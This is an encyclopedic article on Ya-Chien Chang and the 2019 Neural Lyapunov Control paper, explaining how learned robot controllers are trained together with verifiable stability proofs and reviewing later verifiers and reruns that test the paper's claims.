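# Ya-Chien Chang: research on learned controllers with stability guarantees

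## Chang's career and the problem of proving a controller stable

Ya-Chien Chang is a researcher in robotics and machine learning who works on learned controllers. A controller is a rule that maps the current state of a machine, such as its position and speed, to an action, such as a motor torque. In reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and error, a controller is called a policy. Chang is known mainly as first author of *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), written with Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao. The paper shows how to train a controller together with a mathematical function that proves the controlled machine stable. Most learned controllers are supported only by test runs, which cover only the starting states tried.

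Chang did their doctoral work in Gao's group in computer science and engineering at the University of California, San Diego. Gao's homepage, *Sean/Sicun Gao*, lists Chang as a former group member who received a PhD in 2025 and then became a research scientist at Familiar Machines and Magic. Web searches turned up no record of the dissertation's title, date or committee, and no account of Chang's earlier education.

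Familiar Machines and Magic, a startup led by former iRobot chief executive Colin Angle, makes a furry four-legged companion robot about the size of a small dog. Angle plans to sell it from 2027 (Crowe, *Inside Colin Angle's bid to build companion robots*, 2026). The robot has no screen and does not speak. According to Banino (*The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, 2026), its personality develops as its owner's relationship with it deepens.

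The entry *Ya-Chien Chang* in a database of computer-science authors lists five papers between 2019 and 2025. A sixth, *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, came out in March 2026 with Chang as third author and UC San Diego as the only affiliation. Gao is a coauthor of all six. All six are technical, and no public position of Chang's on AI risk has turned up. The 2019 paper cites one work from the safety literature, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others. The citation is in the introduction, which names sample complexity (the amount of experience that training requires), interpretability and safety as obstacles to using deep reinforcement learning in practical control.

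Gao came to robotics from logic. According to Gao's curriculum vitae, Gao earned a doctorate in logic from Carnegie Mellon in 2012 under Edmund Clarke and Jeremy Avigad, did postdoctoral work there and at MIT, and took a post at UC San Diego in July 2017. Gao leads the development of dReal, the solver that produces the proofs in the 2019 paper. dReal handles nonlinear constraints over the real numbers. Given a set of inequalities, which may contain sines or exponentials, it either proves that no numbers satisfy them or returns numbers that satisfy a very slightly loosened version. UC San Diego's profile *Sicun Gao* lists the Toyota Research Institute, NASA and a British hospital, the Royal Victoria Infirmary, as users of dReal.

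Roohi was a postdoc in the group from 2018 to 2020 and then became an applied scientist at Amazon. In 2019 Roohi and Gao, who wrote *Neural Lyapunov Control* with Chang, also published *Numerically-Robust Inductive Proof Rules for Continuous Dynamical Systems* with five others, so they were already working on how to prove properties of systems that change over time using a computer that rounds its numbers.

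### The inverted pendulum

The simplest machine in the 2019 paper is the inverted pendulum, a rod on a pivot that a motor has to keep upright. Its state consists of two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The motor supplies a torque u. In suitable units, and without friction, the rod moves according to

dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = sin θ + u.

The term sin θ accounts for gravity. It is zero when the rod is upright and largest when the rod is horizontal. If the rod is upright and at rest with the motor off, it stays there, so this state is an equilibrium, but without control the slightest push topples the rod.

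A feedback controller computes the motor's torque from the current state. Once an engineer has fixed the rule u(θ, ω), the state alone determines what happens next, so the controlled system can be written as dx/dt = f(x), where x is the list of state variables and the target is at x = 0.

"Balanced" can mean either of two things here. The system is stable at the target if, for every tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that any motion starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, motions that start close enough to the target converge to it. The torque u = −3θ pushes the rod back in proportion to its lean. Without friction, the rod then rocks about the upright position forever, so the system is stable but not asymptotically stable. With u = −3θ − 3ω, the motor also resists the rod's speed, so the rocking dies out and the system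 is asymptotically stable.

Simulation can make this last claim plausible but cannot prove it, because the definitions cover infinitely many starting states and unlimited time.

### Lyapunov functions

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way round this in the 1890s. A physical system comes to rest as it loses energy, so one looks for some quantity that behaves like energy and shows that it keeps falling. In the form that Chang and colleagues use, a Lyapunov function is a smooth function V of the state that meets three conditions on a domain D around the target:

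- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in D;
- the Lie derivative of V is below zero at every other state in D.

The Lie derivative is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, it equals (∂V/∂x₁)f₁(x) + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)fₙ(x), the slope of V in each direction times the system's speed in that direction, added together. Computing it requires no simulation. If the three conditions hold, the system is asymptotically stable, so one can prove a claim about the entire future of every motion by checking an inequality state by state.

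The hard part is finding V. For the pendulum with u = −3θ − 3ω the obvious candidate is an energy, E = ½ω² + (3/2)θ² + cos θ − 1, where the motor's restoring torque acts like a spring. E is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Its Lie derivative comes out as −3ω², which is zero whenever ω is zero, for instance at the instant when the leaning rod has stopped and is about to swing back. The third condition requires a strictly negative value there, so E fails, even though the rod really does settle. (A later theorem, LaSalle's invariance principle, can rescue such cases. The 2019 method works with the strict conditions.)

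A slightly skewed function succeeds:

V = θ² + (θ + ω)².

Its Lie derivative is −4θ² − 6θω − 4ω² − 2(θ + ω)(θ − sin θ). The sum of the first three terms is negative at every state except the target. The last term can be positive, but some algebra shows that it never outweighs the others. So V is a Lyapunov function, and the rod settles from any starting state, provided the motor can deliver whatever torque the rule requires.

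That took a lucky choice of V and a page of algebra for a system with only two state variables and one sine term. The 2019 paper also covers a hovering ducted fan with six state variables, for which the same work by hand would be much more laborious.

### The region of attraction

Usually the conditions hold only on a limited domain D. Even if V decreases everywhere in D, a motion that starts there can still leave D and enter states where nobody has checked the conditions. Chang and colleagues note that the Lyapunov conditions alone do not establish safety, since the system may stray far before it comes back.

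The remedy is to look at the sets where V is at most some number β. If such a set lies entirely inside D, no motion can leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. Chang and colleagues call a set of this kind a region of attraction: every motion that starts there stays there and settles at the target. (Many textbooks use the term for the full set of starting states that eventually settle, which is generally larger and seldom known exactly.)

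Suppose someone has verified the conditions for V = θ² + (θ + ω)² only for states within distance 1 of the target. The sets where V is at most β are slanted ellipses, and the largest one that fits in this disc covers about 38 percent of its area. The controller may also work from the other 62 percent, but this V gives no guarantee there. A function with rounder sets would cover more of the disc with the same controller. The size of the guaranteed region therefore depends on the choice of V as well as on the machine, and Chang and colleagues treat it as the most important practical measure of a stabilizing controller.

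### What the older methods could prove

The usual starting point for stabilizing a nonlinear machine is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. It replaces the true equations with a linear approximation near the target, which for the pendulum means writing θ in place of sin θ. The engineer chooses a cost function that penalizes squared deviation and squared effort, then solves a standard matrix equation, the Riccati equation, to get both the best controller and a Lyapunov function for the linear model. If the cost is the total over time of 3θ² + 3ω² + u², the controller is exactly u = −3θ − 3ω and the Lyapunov function is 6θ² + 6θω + 3ω². The lucky choice of V above came from dividing this function by three.

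The guarantee holds for the real machine only where the linear approximation is good. The linear model overstates the pull of gravity by 0.2 percent at a lean of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), by 19 percent at 1 radian, and by 57 percent when the rod is horizontal. LQR theory guarantees that some neighborhood of the target is safe but does not specify its size.

With unlimited torque, the LQR controller can balance the pendulum from any starting state, because gravity pulls on the rod less strongly than the linear model predicts. But if the motor can supply only half the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, a rod released from rest at 45 degrees falls away from upright whatever the controller does. The LQR calculation is the same with or without this limit, because the motor never reaches it close to the target. Finding where the guarantee ends therefore requires the nonlinear equations.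 Engineers who use only the linear ones must keep the machine close to its target. Chang and colleagues, citing the roboticist Russ Tedrake's course notes, blame this dependence on linearization for the difficulty of agile robot locomotion.

Sum-of-squares methods keep more of the nonlinearity. They use the fact that a polynomial written as a sum of squares, such as θ² + (θ + ω)², can never be negative. A computer can search for such polynomials efficiently because the task reduces to finding a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a convex optimization problem called a semidefinite program. The engineer looks for a polynomial V such that both V and the negative of its Lie derivative are sums of squares, with a small margin to keep the inequalities strict. Chang and colleagues cite Pablo Parrilo's 2000 doctoral thesis for the approach and acknowledge that a rich theory has developed around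 it.

Their complaints are mostly practical. The method needs polynomial equations of motion, but a pendulum's equations contain a sine. Replacing sin θ with θ − θ³/6 is very accurate near upright and badly wrong when the rod hangs down, and the proof then applies to the approximation rather than the original equations. Extra variables for the sine and cosine sometimes avoid this problem, but they make the search larger. The matrices can also become large. For a system with six state variables, a general polynomial of degree 4 leads to a 28-by-28 matrix and one of degree 8 to a 210-by-210 matrix.

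Rounding is another difficulty, because a semidefinite solver works in finite precision and may return a matrix that only nearly meets the constraints. Near the target, V and its Lie derivative both approach zero, so a tiny error can flip the sign of either. Chang and colleagues say this makes it very hard to find solutions that fully satisfy the Lyapunov conditions.

Chang and colleagues also argue for neural networks, which are not tied to polynomial form, by citing theoretical results such as one from 2011. Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Parrilo proved that the system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y settles at the origin from every starting point and yet has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, although ln(1 + x²) + y² is a Lyapunov function for it. Roughly, x can first grow exponentially in the starting value of y, and no polynomial can keep decreasing along such a path. This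 argument seems weaker than the practical ones. The theorem concerns the whole plane, whereas Chang and colleagues verified their functions in the 2019 paper on bounded domains, where polynomials can approximate a smooth function as closely as one likes, though perhaps only at a degree that no solver could handle.

If the controller u is also unknown, the problem is no longer convex, because the Lie derivative of V contains u and so multiplies the unknown coefficients of V by those of u. A common workaround is to alternate between fixing V to solve for u and fixing u to solve for V. Earlier methods that learned polynomial Lyapunov functions from counterexamples also had to handle these products, and according to Chang and colleagues, they could not learn an explicit controller and its Lyapunov function together.

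## 2019: training a controller and its stability proof together

Chang and colleagues handled the products of unknowns by accepting a nonconvex problem. Gradient descent adjusts V and the controller together, but it isn't guaranteed to find a working pair. A separate program, the falsifier, then searches the domain for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If it proves that no such state exists, the pair is valid regardless of how gradient descent found it.

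### The training loop

The controller starts as the LQR solution for the linearized machine. Gradient descent makes only local improvements, and Chang and colleagues found it hard to learn a good controller from random starting numbers. V can start as a random neural network,

V(x) = tanh(W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂),

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. These networks are tiny. The one for the pendulum has 25 adjustable numbers, and its controller, u = −k₁θ − k₂ω, has two. The algorithm would also accept a nonlinear controller, but in practice Chang and colleagues almost always used linear ones.

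Chang and colleagues used tanh units and ruled out ReLU units, which are common in deep networks, because the falsifier needs a formula for the Lie derivative that holds at every state. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. A ReLU network therefore has no well-defined slope at some states, so the Lie derivative does not exist there. A conference reviewer asked whether this mattered in practice, and other researchers later built verifiers for piecewise-linear networks.

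For training, the program draws N states x₁, …, x_N from the domain and computes the empirical Lyapunov risk. Writing V̇ for the Lie derivative of V, this is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V̇(xᵢ))] + V(0)².

The first term inside the brackets is positive wherever V is negative, and the second is positive wherever V increases as the system moves. The last term penalizes any nonzero value of V at the target. Because V̇ depends on both V and the controller, each training step uses the gradient of L to adjust both.

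A true Lyapunov function has zero risk. The reverse does not hold: the function that is zero everywhere also has zero risk, and so does any function that breaks the conditions only between the sampled states. When training has converged, the falsifier therefore looks for a state in the domain that satisfies

x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0).

The first inequality excludes a small ball around the target. (This ε is unrelated to the tolerance in the definition of stability.) If the falsifier finds such a state, the state joins the training set and training resumes. The loop ends when the falsifier proves that no such state exists.

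### An example with one state variable

Take the system dx/dt = x³ + u on the domain from −2 to 2. Near the target the cubic term is negligible, so the linear model is just dx/dt = u. LQR with equal weights on deviation and effort gives u = −x, with V = x² as the Lyapunov function of the linear model. For the true system the Lie derivative is

V̇ = 2x(x³ − x) = 2x⁴ − 2x².

Suppose the first training states are 0.3, 0.5 and −0.8. V̇ is negative at all of them, so the risk is zero and training changes nothing. The falsifier searches the whole domain and can return x = 1.5, where V̇ = +5.625. The controller itself has to change, because the system diverges from 1.5 whatever V is chosen.

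With V fixed at x² for simplicity and a controller u = −kx, V̇ = 2x²(x² − k). If the training set includes x = 1.5, the risk is (10.125 − 4.5k)/4 until k reaches 2.25. At Chang and colleagues' learning rate of 0.01, each step raises k by about 0.011, so k takes 112 steps to go from 1 to past 2.25. The controller then works at x = 1.5 but still fails farther from the origin. If the falsifier next returns x = 2, training raises k to about 4.

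Any k above 4 satisfies the conditions on the whole domain. With u = −5x, for instance, V̇ = 2x²(x² − 5), which is negative at every nonzero x with |x| ≤ 2. The system also recovers from more states with this controller: |x| < √5 (about 2.24), compared with |x| < 1 before.

### What dReal guarantees

The 2019 paper uses dReal as its falsifier. Checking the conditions means finding the state where a highly nonconvex function takes its worst value. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. dReal cuts the domain into boxes and computes bounds that hold across an entire box. It discards a box if the bounds rule out a violation and otherwise splits it.

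In the example with u = −5x, one box can be enough for all the states between 0.5 and 2. In that box, 2x² lies between 0.5 and 8, and x² − 5 lies between −4.75 and −1, so their product is at most −0.5 at every state. With more state variables and a network in place of x², the bounds become looser, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Some boxes may remain undecided however small they get, because V̇ is very close to zero there. dReal then returns a point that satisfies the constraint loosened by about δ, a precision the user chooses. It may raise a false alarm but can never miss a real violation, a property that Gao, Avigad and Clarke call delta-completeness. A larger δ means more false alarms but does not weaken a proof.

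Suppose k = 4.001 in the example. At x = 2 the Lie derivative is −0.008, so the condition holds, but with δ = 0.01 dReal may still return x = 2 as a counterexample. Chang and colleagues point out that such false counterexamples do not affect correctness, because counterexamples enter the training set without labels. The learner computes the risk at x = 2 and gets zero. But a point with zero risk does not cause training to change anything, so the falsifier may return the same point again, and the loop could fail to end.

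This also explains the ball around the target, where V and V̇ both approach zero. In the example, V = x² is below 0.01 whenever |x| is below 0.1, so with δ = 0.01 dReal could keep returning states from that interval forever.

A reviewer found the paper's originality hard to judge, since others had already trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions and others had used counterexamples from a solver. The paper's supplement, *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, sets out the differences. In 2018, Spencer Richards, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause trained a network to find the region of attraction of a given controller, but they checked it by sampling. Hadi Ravanbakhsh and Sriram Sankaranarayanan learned from counterexamples but replaced sines with polynomials, so they could not fully guarantee the behavior of the original system. Chang and colleagues combined a network with a complete check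 and also learned the controller.

### Enlarging the region of attraction

To get rounder level sets (the sets where V is at most β), which fill more of the domain, Chang and colleagues add a term to the risk,

(1/N) Σᵢ (‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ)),

where ‖xᵢ‖ is the distance of the state from the target and α is a number that the engineer sets. They describe the term as controlling how fast V rises with distance from the target, and they report that it can strongly affect the learned controller. In one comparison, they show the region growing once they add it.

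The formula as printed does not quite match that description. The distance ‖xᵢ‖ does not depend on the network or the controller, so its gradient is zero and the term only rewards large values of V. Penalizing the square of ‖xᵢ‖ − αV(xᵢ) would do what the text describes, because it would pull V toward a cone, whose level sets are round.

### The experiments

Chang and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of machine: the pendulum, the ducted fan, a wheeled vehicle that has to follow a circular path, and a chain of rigid links, each with its own motor, that has to balance upright. The vehicle's state consists of its distance from the path and its heading error. Training used 500 sampled states for the pendulum and the vehicle and 1,000 for the other two. The times in the table have no unit but are presumably in seconds.

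| Machine | State variables | Radius of the checked domain | Learning time | Falsifier time | Iterations | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 | 0.04 |
| Path following | 2 | 0.8 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 | 0.01 |
| Ducted fan | 6 | not stated | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 | 0.01 |
| Two-link balancing | 4 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 | 0.01 |

The falsifier takes far longer on the larger machines, though learning still accounts for most of the total time. It is not certain which machine the last row describes. In the conference proceedings, the row is labeled "Humanoid Balancing" and the text describes a three-link chain with six state variables. A later version of the paper has the same numbers under "2-Link Balancing". The appendix gives a learned function for each chain, both for a domain of radius 0.5. The later version also ends more modestly. In 2019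 the authors expected deep learning to provide "immediate solutions to many core problems" in robot control design, which became "better solutions to core problems" in the revision.

The main result is a region of attraction 300% to 600% larger than LQR's. The pendulum example has the most published detail, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. Chang and colleagues verified the learned V out to a distance of 6 from the target. They give the regions of attraction from the older methods as ellipses, 1.75 by 1.2 for sum-of-squares and 6 by 0.1 for LQR. These ellipses are not comparable to the disc of radius 6, because the learned region of attraction is only the largest level set of V that fits inside the disc.

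According to a figure caption, that level set is three times as large as the LQR region, but the sum-of-squares ellipse has 3.5 times the area of the LQR ellipse. If the caption refers to the same LQR ellipse, the level set is smaller than the sum-of-squares ellipse. More likely, the caption refers to a larger LQR region that Chang and colleagues mention in passing, found by ignoring the linearization error.

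Their criticism of the sum-of-squares result is also puzzling. They say that the pendulum was the only example in which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's complete check, and that many simulated motions starting inside its region escape. The two statements cannot both be true of the same region and controller, because passing the check on that region rules out escape.

The pendulum is also an easy case, because the LQR controller already balances the rod from every starting state if the motor is strong enough. The comparison therefore measures how much each method could prove, and it is weak evidence of which controller balances better. The proof also assumes a very strong motor. With the learned controller in the appendix, u = −23.17θ − 6.80ω, the torque at the edge of the disc can reach almost 200 times the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal.

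For the double pendulum, there is more evidence that learning improved the controller itself. According to the appendix, a threefold enlargement is partly due to the differences between the learned controller and LQR, and a simulation in the paper shows the balancing robot oscillating less.

### How much is proved

The paper's definitions and brief remarks place several limits on the "end-to-end correctness guarantee" promised in its abstract, and some of these limits matter much more than others.

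Excluding the ball around the target is a fairly mild limitation. Chang and colleagues do so to avoid arithmetic underflow and the numerical trouble that sum-of-squares solvers have near the target. They regard disturbances that small as physically insignificant and note that the exclusion does not affect level sets outside the ball. This seems reasonable, but the resulting guarantee is weaker than asymptotic stability. The proof shows that the machine gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it settles there. If a motion starts in a level set that lies inside the domain and contains the ball, V must keep falling until the motion enters the ball. The motion may leave again, but V cannot then exceed its highest value in the ball.

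A linear analysis can often show that the system does settle from some neighborhood of the target, but that neighborhood must also be shown to be large enough to cover the excluded ball. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that, for a suitably stable system, some network meets the conditions everywhere except in an arbitrarily small neighborhood of the target, though this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that network.

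The 2019 paper defines the size of the ball inconsistently. In the falsifier's constraint ε is the square of the radius, but the algorithm listing calls ε the radius. For the pendulum's final value of 0.04, the ball reaches to a lean of 11 degrees on the first reading and about 2 degrees on the second. The smaller lean is easier to call insignificant. During training, Chang and colleagues used ε = 0.25 for every machine. If that is a squared radius, the ball has radius 0.5 and fills the entire domain of the two-link robot, so the falsifier would have had almost nothing to check until the final verification with a smaller ε.

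The condition V(0) = 0 appears in the training loss but not in the constraint that dReal checks, and the weights printed in the appendix show that training did not always achieve it. Putting x = 0 into the printed networks gives about 0.21 for the pendulum, 0.27 for path following and 0.70 for the two-link robot, on a scale where V cannot exceed 1. For the ducted fan and the three-link robot, the value is below 0.01. Several of the printed functions therefore do not strictly meet the paper's definition of a Lyapunov function. This probably matters little, because subtracting a constant from V leaves the Lie derivative unchanged, and the argument that a motion must reach the ball depends only on V continuing to fall.

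A more serious problem is that Chang and colleagues loosened the conditions for the ducted fan and the link robots. They say they relaxed them "slightly" after learning had converged, to avoid numerical issues in dReal, and they refer readers to the project page for the effect, but the page's text does not discuss it. The size of the relaxation matters because a level set traps a motion only if V cannot rise at its edge. If the relaxed check allows V to rise even very slowly, a motion could in principle leave the set over time. Without a bound on the relaxation and an argument that it is harmless, the strict guarantee covers only the pendulum and the path-following vehicle. These have two state variables each and are also the machines that the older methods handle most easily.

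Any such proof also covers only the equations given to the solver. With the controller printed in the appendix, the ducted fan produces no thrust at the target and would fall, so the appendix's equations for the fan are presumably misprinted. Adding the missing hover thrust does not fix them, because the height correction then has the wrong sign. Someone trying to reproduce the result would have to guess which equations dReal checked. One reviewer had already judged the experiments difficult to reproduce from the information in the submission.

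The same reviewer asked how often the method fails to find a stable controller, and whether it fails more often on larger machines. The published paper gives no failure rate. This is a gap because the loop may run forever, and the engineer then cannot tell whether the machine is impossible to stabilize, the network is too small or training got stuck. Another reviewer wanted a test on a physical robot and was disappointed that Chang and colleagues replied only that they could add one. The published paper contains none. According to the summary of the reviews, the paper is novel but needs better experiments and more discussion of how generally the method applies. Reviewers had asked in particular about legged robots, whose equations change abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and about machines whose exact equations are unknown. The 2019 method needs equations that are smooth enough and written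 down in advance.

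## 2020 to 2026: how other researchers tested and extended the method

Between 2021 and 2024 other researchers removed the main restrictions of the 2019 loop one at a time.

Hongkai Dai and colleagues (2021) worked in discrete time, where the controller acts at fixed intervals and V only has to be lower at the next step than it is now. This condition involves no slope, so the networks can contain ReLU units, and the controller can also be a network. They used mixed-integer programming instead of dReal, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each ReLU unit is switched on. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) credits Junlin Wu and colleagues (2023) with extending this approach from neural-network models of a machine to general nonlinear equations. Wu's group also sped up training by finding counterexamples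 with gradient search, which takes less computation than calling a solver.

Ruikun Zhou and colleagues (2022) dealt with machines whose equations are unknown. They trained one network to imitate the machine and required V to fall fast enough to offset the imitation error. Lujie Yang and colleagues (2024) gave guarantees for controllers that receive only sensor outputs, not the full state. *Verified Path Following Using Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2022) applies the method to a vehicle controller, gives a proof for gently curving paths, and shows how properties of V extend the proof to sharper curves.

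### From dReal to verifiers built for neural networks

Gao said in 2024 that scalability is the key bottleneck. For example, in a discrete-time system whose next state is 0.9x, the function V(x) = x falls by 0.1x at every step when x is positive. A solver might try to prove that V falls for all x between 1 and 2 by bounding its current and next values separately. The current value lies between 1 and 2, and the next value lies between 0.9 and 1.8. These bounds show only that V falls by at least 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, which does not rule out an increase. The solver has to split the interval into at least seven pieces before every bound is positive. If each of six state variables needed seven pieces, there would be 117,649 boxes to check.

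A neural-network verifier tracks how each part depends on x. It bounds the fall from below by the line 0.1x, which is at least 0.1 on this interval, so one piece is enough.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how the verifier α,β-CROWN handles the curved units in real networks. It encloses each unit between two straight lines and combines the lines into one linear lower bound for the whole expression. If that bound is positive throughout a box, the verifier has verified the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tries again on the smaller pieces, where the lines fit more tightly. A graphics processor (GPU) can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, whereas dReal runs on ordinary processors.

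Parallel hardware accounts for only part of the gain in speed. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) built a verifier that uses limits on how sharply V can bend. With these limits, the error of a bound shrinks with the square of the box's width or faster, rather than in proportion to the width. To check that V falls for a pendulum, dReal took about 989 seconds in two runs and ran for more than an hour in two others. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds. Wei and colleagues' verifier took 0.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a GPU made almost no difference.

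The GPU helps more with larger systems. It cut the time for the same check on a six-variable quadrotor from 1.9 hours to about 8 minutes. But an eight-variable robot arm still took 9.5 hours, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the work grows rapidly with the number of variables. According to their worst-case analysis, demanding 100 times more precision for a smooth function of six variables multiplies the number of boxes by up to a trillion with the simplest bounds, and by up to a million with bounds that use the slope.

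Stability is now also a competition task for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, in which a verifier must certify the stability of a controlled quadrotor. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies only to that network. dReal remains useful for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) reports a dReal proof for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a system with three state variables.

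### Learning where the stable region ends

A faster verifier does not help if training fails to produce a good pair of V and controller. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues mainly changed how training states are chosen. For the four-variable cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, the region they eventually found fills less than 1 percent of the training domain, so almost all random samples would fall outside it.

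Their remedy comes from a theorem by the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov. They train V to approximate

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where x(t) is the motion that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral adds up the machine's distance from the target over time. It is finite if the machine settles quickly enough and infinite if the machine never settles, in which case W equals 1. The edge of the set where W is below 1 is therefore the edge of the full set of starting states that settle, and an approximate W shows the program roughly where that edge lies.

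In the first stage, gradient search picks one batch of states from inside the current estimate and another where V is close to 1. The program also simulates motions from inside the estimate and enlarges the training domain to include the farthest states that converging motions visit. It simulates only a short stretch of each motion and uses the network's own estimate for the rest. The second stage resembles the 2019 loop. Gradient search finds states where V does not decrease, and training corrects these violations. α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues extended to handle Lie derivatives, then attempts the proof.

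They also prove a slightly different result. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂, instead of excluding a ball, and check that V falls wherever its value is between them and that no motion with V at most c₂ leaves through the edge of the domain. Every motion that starts with V at most c₂ then reaches the smaller set, where V is at most c₁, and stays there. If the verifier finds a counterexample near one of the levels, it moves that level and keeps the boxes already proved.

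The table shows selected results. Each figure for a region is the average volume over five training runs, and volumes are comparable only within a row. The "best earlier method" is the better of the discrete-time methods that Li and colleagues reran.

| Machine | State variables | Region, best earlier method | Region, two-stage method | Evidence for the two-stage region | dReal time | α,β-CROWN time |
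|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | proof | 1,480 s | 3.6 s |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | proof | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
| Path tracking, wide steering range | 2 | 24 | 122 | proof | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | proof | no result | 21 hours |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 45 | 6.6 million | search for counterexamples | no result | 58 hours (partial proof) |
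| 3D quadrotor | 12 | none | 1.2 billion | simulation | not tried | not tried |

The weak-motor result is impressive because the motor can supply only 2 percent more torque than is needed to hold the rod horizontal. The two-stage method succeeded in all five runs, while the earlier methods succeeded in two or three. The 330-fold gain on the cart-pole is less certain, since the best earlier method succeeded in only one of five runs.

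The largest gains are also the least proved. For the 2D quadrotor, the 58-hour computation proves that motions cannot leave a smaller set, but not that they settle. For the 12-variable quadrotor, gradient search could still find states where V does not decrease. More than a million simulated motions all converged, but Lyapunov functions were supposed to provide stronger evidence than simulation.

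Li and colleagues did not rerun the 2019 method because they found an error in its released code. A vehicle following a circular path has to keep turning even when it is exactly on the path. The code's controller has no constant term, so it applies no steering at the target and the vehicle drifts off. At 2 meters per second on a circle of radius 10 meters, a controller that adds 4 radians per second of turning for each meter of error would settle about 5 centimeters off the path. The falsifier does not check a small ball around the target, so it can miss an offset that small. Adding the constant turning rate fixes the error, so the fault is in this example and not in the method.

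### The case against training on the Lyapunov conditions

In *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025) object to the 2019 training loss, which adds up penalties for the separate Lyapunov conditions. They argue that the right weights for these penalties are hard to find and may stop working when the machine changes. They also object to the excluded ball, which they blame for V functions that pass the check but don't prove stability.

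A one-variable example shows how that can happen. In the system dx/dt = x, every motion that starts away from zero moves ever farther from it. Yet V = 5 − x² is positive for |x| ≤ 2, and its Lie derivative, −2x², is negative everywhere except at zero. Outside any small ball around zero, V therefore meets both conditions that the 2019 falsifier checks. Only the V(0)² term in the training loss penalizes it. The falsifier does not check whether some sublevel set of V contains the ball and lies inside the domain, and here none does. Wei and colleagues include such a check and still exclude a ball, so excluding the ball seems less to blame than Lu and colleagues suggest.

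Their remedy is to build most of the conditions into the formulas. With the target at zero, they write

V(x) = ‖φ(x) − φ(0)‖² + k log(1 + (x₁ + … + xₙ)²),

where φ is a network and k is a positive constant. V is then zero at the target and never negative. They compute the controller from V: it cancels whatever the machine's own motion adds to V and then pushes V down further. Training mainly has to deal with states where the motor reaches its limit.

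The second term in V is supposed to make V strictly positive away from the target. As printed, it does not, because it is zero wherever the state variables sum to zero, such as at θ = 1 and ω = −1. Replacing the squared sum with a sum of squares would fix this.

Lu and colleagues tested the methods on 150 pendulum cases and 90 path-following cases, varying the machine and the random seed. Their own method succeeded in 90 percent of the pendulum cases and 56 percent of the path-following cases. With an extra term that shapes V, similar to the one in the 2019 paper, those rates were 99 and 97 percent. They judged success by testing a dense grid of states, which is not a proof. The pendulum grid has about 4,000 points along each axis, so using the same spacing with six variables would be infeasible.

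### Reruns of the 2019 method

In the same tests, the 2019 method succeeded in 55 percent of the pendulum cases, or 89 percent with the shaping term, and in none of the path-following cases. It was the fastest method on the pendulum, taking 15 seconds per successful case with shaping, compared with 149 seconds for Lu and colleagues' method.

Wei and colleagues did get the method to work on path following. The difference in results probably comes from the task. Their vehicle followed a circle of radius 10 and strayed at most 1 from it. Lu and colleagues used circles with radii around 1 and a domain reaching 0.8 inside the path. On the tightest circle, this domain reaches almost to the center, where the direction of the path changes extremely fast as the vehicle moves.

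The next table gives the share of the state space that each method's region covers in Wei and colleagues' tests.

| Machine | State variables | LQR | 2019 method | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 23.3% | 28.6% | 71.9–75.2% |
| Path following | 2 | 50.6% | 44.1% | 62.1–63.9% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1% | 2.6% | 39.8–41.9% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.2% | did not converge | 5.4% |

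On the pendulum, the 2019 method's gain over LQR was only 23 percent. Lu and colleagues found that its region was no larger than LQR's without the shaping term (6.84 against 6.86) and 2.3 times as large with it. On path following, the 2019 method did worse than LQR and used about eight times as much control effort. It did much better than LQR on the third-order system, and its pendulum controller settled faster than either alternative. Both reruns come from researchers with a rival method, who may not have tuned the 2019 code as carefully as their own. Still, the results make it doubtful that the large gains over LQR that Chang and colleagues reported are typical.

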